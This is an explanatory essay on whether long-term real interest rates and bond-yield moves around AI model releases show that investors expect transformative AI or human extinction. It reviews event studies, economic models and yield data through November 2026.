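Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an extreme example. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5 on average, so borrowing looks like a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100%.

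### The argument from low rates

Chow and his colleagues published their essay online in January 2023 to challenge people who thought transformative AI was close. Their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines good transformative AI as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and bad transformative AI as AI that causes human extinction. Investors who expected either should have demanded high real interest rates, but the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

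To estimate how high the 30-year real interest rate should have been, they used a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising in steps to 4% a year. They assumed that such AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year. Their model produced a rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if people expected no transformative AI.

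The model overestimates real rates: its lower prediction, 2.8%, was well above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on the gap between its two predictions, about three percentage points. The gap is much larger if transformative AI is expected sooner. A 50% chance of it within ten years would add 6.5 points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13. Real rates had never exceeded 5% in their data. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or the bond market was badly wrong.

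In Chow and colleagues' model, interest rates reveal much more about when investors expect transformative AI to arrive than about whether they expect it to be deadly. Raising the chance that it kills everyone from 0% to 100% increased the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither utopia nor doom, but we couldn't infer from high rates which one they expected.

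The theory has better evidence for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. Nobody can make the same comparison for extinction, because there is no record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues looked instead at people who got news that changed how long they expected to live. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, though Chow and colleagues consider that evidence weak.

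These studies show that people plan differently when they expect to die sooner. But worry about AI rests on an argument that experts dispute, so it probably doesn't affect behaviour in the same way as a gene test, which gives a definite answer about one person.

### Why investors might be afraid and rates still low

Traders usually correct a wrong price because they can profit from doing so. A trader who thinks real rates are too low can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply once rates have risen. If the trader is right about extinction, however, there may be no time to collect the profit.

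Chow and colleagues reply that the trader can profit before the catastrophe, as soon as other investors become frightened. The bet fails only if AI takes over so suddenly that those investors have no time to react. They also point out that investors can collectively be very perceptive. Judging by share prices after the *Challenger* explosion, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before anyone had published the cause.

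That comparison overstates how much bond prices can reveal. A trader who suspected the right company in 1986 could expect an answer within months, whereas someone betting against bonds over fear of AI might have to wait decades and pay interest on the borrowed bonds throughout. Even a profit would be weak evidence that AI was the cause. Between the end of 2022 and November 2026, the 30-year real rate rose by about 1.6 points, enough to cut the price of a typical fund of long inflation-protected bonds by roughly 30%. Anyone who had bet against such a fund would have done well, even if the rise had nothing to do with AI.

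People who expect extinction could also borrow and spend, which would benefit them even if other investors never came to agree with them, but few seem likely to do so. A worker who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still has a 90% chance of needing a pension, and poverty in old age is a more familiar fear. Banks also won't lend ordinary people large sums for 30 years without a house as security. And because interest rates depend on how much money people save, rich investors' beliefs affect rates more than poor investors' beliefs do. As a rough estimate, if people who own a tenth of all wealth came to believe in a 1% yearly risk of extinction and acted on it, the real rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

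Uncertainty about AI pushes interest rates down by giving people a reason to save. Someone who thinks AI might make them rich, but might also make them unemployable, has a reason to save more in case they can't find work. So does someone who fears a disaster with survivors, like the one in Paul Tudor Jones's proposition, in which half of humanity dies, because the survivors would badly need their savings. Fear of an AI-designed virus that left survivors could therefore lower interest rates, while fear of extinction could raise them. If investors feared both, rates might not change.

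Even the link between growth and interest rates is less certain than it looks. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the link depends on the kind of growth. If people just get more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later, so they have less reason to save. But growth can also bring new products, and a treatment that added 50 healthy years to people's lives would give them a strong reason to save.

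Low interest rates in 2022 were good evidence that investors as a group did not confidently expect extinction or 30% growth within a few years, but much weaker evidence that they had considered a smaller risk of extinction and rejected it.

### Why rates have risen since

Real rates are no longer low. On 23 November 2026 the 30-year real yield was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. That was double the yield at the end of 2022. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reported that four days earlier the Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

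The rise is about half of what Cotra's forecast would have added in Chow and colleagues' model, but Halperin did not think it showed that investors had begun to expect transformative AI. In March 2026, when the rate was 2.75%, he said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that it was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal historical range, and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. He added that AI companies were probably pushing rates up by borrowing heavily to build data centres. Such borrowing can raise rates even if no investor fears or expects transformative AI.

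Other causes of rising yields became more important during 2026. Financial Express's *Why US Treasury yields are hitting levels not seen in decades* lists the war between the United States and Iran, which drove up oil prices, along with the Federal Reserve's response to inflation and US government debt of more than $40 trillion. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expected faster growth. The ordinary ten-year yield had risen about 1.35 percentage points since the war began, and a fifth of that is about a quarter of a point.

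Analysts disagree even about that share. Christian Stracke of PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, thinks the main cause is AI companies' demand for capital. Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution thinks it is government debt. He argues that if AI had been holding up long-term rates, the rate investors demand for lending between 10 and 20 years from now should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply after the November elections. *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt*, in Collection Industry News, reports that it didn't. Neither explanation involves extinction, though one week of trading can't settle which is right.

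In mid-September 2026, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the ordinary ten-year yield passed 5% for the first time in 19 years. Fear of extinction should also have pushed the yield up, but the timing could mislead people, because oil prices had risen by more than 20% in a month and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate on 16 September.

### How bonds react to new AI models

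Many things influence the level of interest rates, so it may be more useful to look at how rates change when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities. They were still lower about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed a similar pattern.

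Thirty events is a small sample, and bond yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could have produced the pattern. In their first test, they replaced the real release dates with random ones from the same calendar years, measured how yields had moved around those dates, and repeated this 5,000 times. If hardly any of the random sets show a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

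This test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is random, but a company may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one. The second test avoids this assumption by keeping the real release dates and shifting the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This requires a long stretch of data after the last release, so the test excludes models released after 7 July 2025.

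Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer at the time of 17 releases, which suggests that progress was faster than expected, and further away at the time of the other 13. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one, after correcting for the many bonds tested. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%.

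| Releases | Test | Within 15 trading days of release | Within 30 trading days of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Faster progress | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Faster progress | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Slower progress | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Slower progress | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

There is fairly good evidence that bond yields fell in the weeks closest to a release, especially when the model suggested fast progress, but weaker evidence that the fall lasted six weeks. The falls around releases that suggested faster progress remained similar when Andrews and Farboodi removed any one date, including the release of two models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were rushing to buy safe bonds. Removing certain groups of two or three dates left a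 fall that chance could more easily explain.

### The wrong direction for fear

An AI model that suggests faster progress should make both extinction and very fast growth seem closer to investors. Either belief should raise interest rates, but rates fell. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI* (2025), a commentary for general readers by the economists Andrews and Farboodi, calls the data a puzzle.

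They estimated what the falls would mean if a formula like the one above were right. After an average release, the real rate for lending between 10 and 20 years ahead was about 0.098 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Investors might have lowered their yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by that amount. Or they might have lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points, since multiplying that by a risk aversion of 2 gives 0.098. A mixture of the two would also fit.

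Over 30 releases, the first possibility implies a total fall of 2.9 percentage points in the yearly probability. Unless the probability rose again between releases, it must have been at least 2.9% a year to begin with, or about 25% over a decade. It is hard to see how investors could have believed that at the end of 2022, when long-term real rates were only about 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi find the estimates surprisingly large and the assumptions behind them implausible.

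They also found that long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which is a more direct reason to doubt that fear of extinction fully explained the price changes. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that both fall due in 2040 would be equally worthless if humanity died out in 2035, so a change in the perceived chance of extinction should change both prices by the same proportion. The larger gain in ordinary bonds may mean that investors also expected lower inflation.

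Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when most investors had not seen the model and had nothing to be reassured by. This timing counts against the argument that yields fall because investors feel safer each time a new model comes out without disaster. Outside testers with early access may explain some of the early movement, but they are more likely to have spread news of a model's abilities than proof of its safety.

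People have drawn very different conclusions from the same falls. An earlier version of the study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No". The revised version concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI seems to move the price of bonds that have no direct connection with it. That inference is reasonable if the pattern is real. But investors can believe that AI will change the whole economy without believing that it could kill everyone, and the falls are not evidence of the second belief.

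### Who gains, who saves and who repays

Several economists have suggested ways that exciting news about AI could lower interest rates without making anyone less hopeful about growth or less afraid of extinction.

Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own shares and other risky investments. People who rely on wages and safe bonds then expect to become poorer, so they save more, which pushes the interest rate down.

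A year earlier, the same economist had reached almost the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025). The paper assumes that people's wealth when transformative AI arrives will determine how much of its labour they control. In the model, households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Both models are coherent, but their results depend heavily on assumptions about who will own AI.

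Another explanation is that AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the gain. Some of those savings go into government bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. This explanation is more optimistic than Maresca's, because yields could fall even if everyone expected a prosperous future.

Faster growth would also bring the US government more tax revenue and make it easier to repay its debts. If good news about AI makes government bonds look safer, investors will accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi partly tested this idea using the market price of insurance against the US government failing to pay. That price did not change much around the releases, which is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out.

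PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI could lower real rates in the medium term, as worried people save more and the government's finances improve, even while it raises growth in the long run. This is consistent with Stracke's view that AI has been pushing yields up, because heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise rates while people's reactions to AI news lower them.

None of these explanations accounts for the difference between fast and slow progress. If good news about AI lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but yields did not clearly rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really disappointing. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly on average even around the slower releases, though by less than around the faster ones. Their explanation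 is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, so it needs testing on new releases.

### Open and closed models

The companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Björkegren examined 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025 in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around closed releases and rose by about ten around open ones. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

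Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved by similar amounts around both kinds of model, so the two should have had similar effects if investors were reacting only to the pace of progress. Björkegren also found no clear difference between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open models.

Someone worried about catastrophe could find support in this contrast. Investors who feared AI-made weapons might have become more alarmed by each open release, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer can't take the model back. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called releasing models this way "sheer catastrophe". But the fear of AI-made weapons is mainly about disasters that some people would survive, and it could just as easily push rates down.

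Yields may also have risen around open models for reasons unrelated to danger. Open models are cheap and available to everyone, so people may expect the gains to spread more widely and feel less need to save. This would fit Maresca's later model, in which rates fall because the gains go to a few. Companies might also borrow to build computer systems to run open models themselves. Björkegren cannot tell these explanations apart, and he warns that the data are limited. In some of his tests, the rise around open models was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields at the time.

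His results make Andrews and Farboodi's larger estimates look less reliable, because their total covers only closed models and so leaves out about half of the releases he counted. But when Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around releases that suggested fast progress, though the evidence was weaker.

### How strong a belief would have to be

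Some beliefs about extinction would raise bond yields too little to detect. The table shows how much each of four beliefs would add to the real interest rate on loans within the period it covers if every investor held that belief and acted on it. The calculation spreads each risk evenly over its period. The first three beliefs are based on estimates by AI researchers.

| Chance of extinction | Yearly risk | Added to the real rate |
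|---|---|---|
| 5% within 100 years (median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers) | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
| 10% by 2070 (the least that Carlsmith's revised estimate allows) | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| 10% within ten years (the least that Evan Hubinger's estimate allows) | 1% | 1 point |
| 50% within ten years | 7% | 7 points |

If every investor in the world adopted the typical researcher's view, the effect would be too small to detect in bond yields. In November 2026 the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 0.185 points in six trading days, more than three times that effect, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The effect of investors adopting Carlsmith's estimate would be about as large as that six-day fall.

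If investors believed that humanity had an even chance of dying out within ten years, real interest rates would be much higher than their current level of around 3%. Investors as a group therefore either do not believe this or are not acting on it. Bond prices cannot establish more than this about fear of extinction, but the finding is still useful because some prominent people in AI give estimates of about that size.

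The ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to November 2026, almost exactly the increase we would expect if investors believed Hubinger's estimate. War, inflation, government debt and corporate borrowing can explain the rise without it, and nothing suggests that investors adopted his view, but it is impossible to tell from the yield whether some did.

Bond yields also reflect the beliefs of people with money to lend, which may differ greatly from the public's. Most of the voters who told pollsters that AI was likely to cause human extinction own few bonds or none. Even if they all stopped saving, long-term rates might change little. Low or falling yields are therefore no reason to think that those voters were insincere.

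A better test would need news that changes investors' fear of extinction without changing their hopes for growth. The release of a new AI model does not meet that condition, because the same abilities can raise both. A resignation like Coxon's comes closer, since an insider's warning is mainly news about danger. But it was a single event, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates eight days later, so even a sharp jump in yields that week would have been weak evidence that the warning had frightened bondholders.
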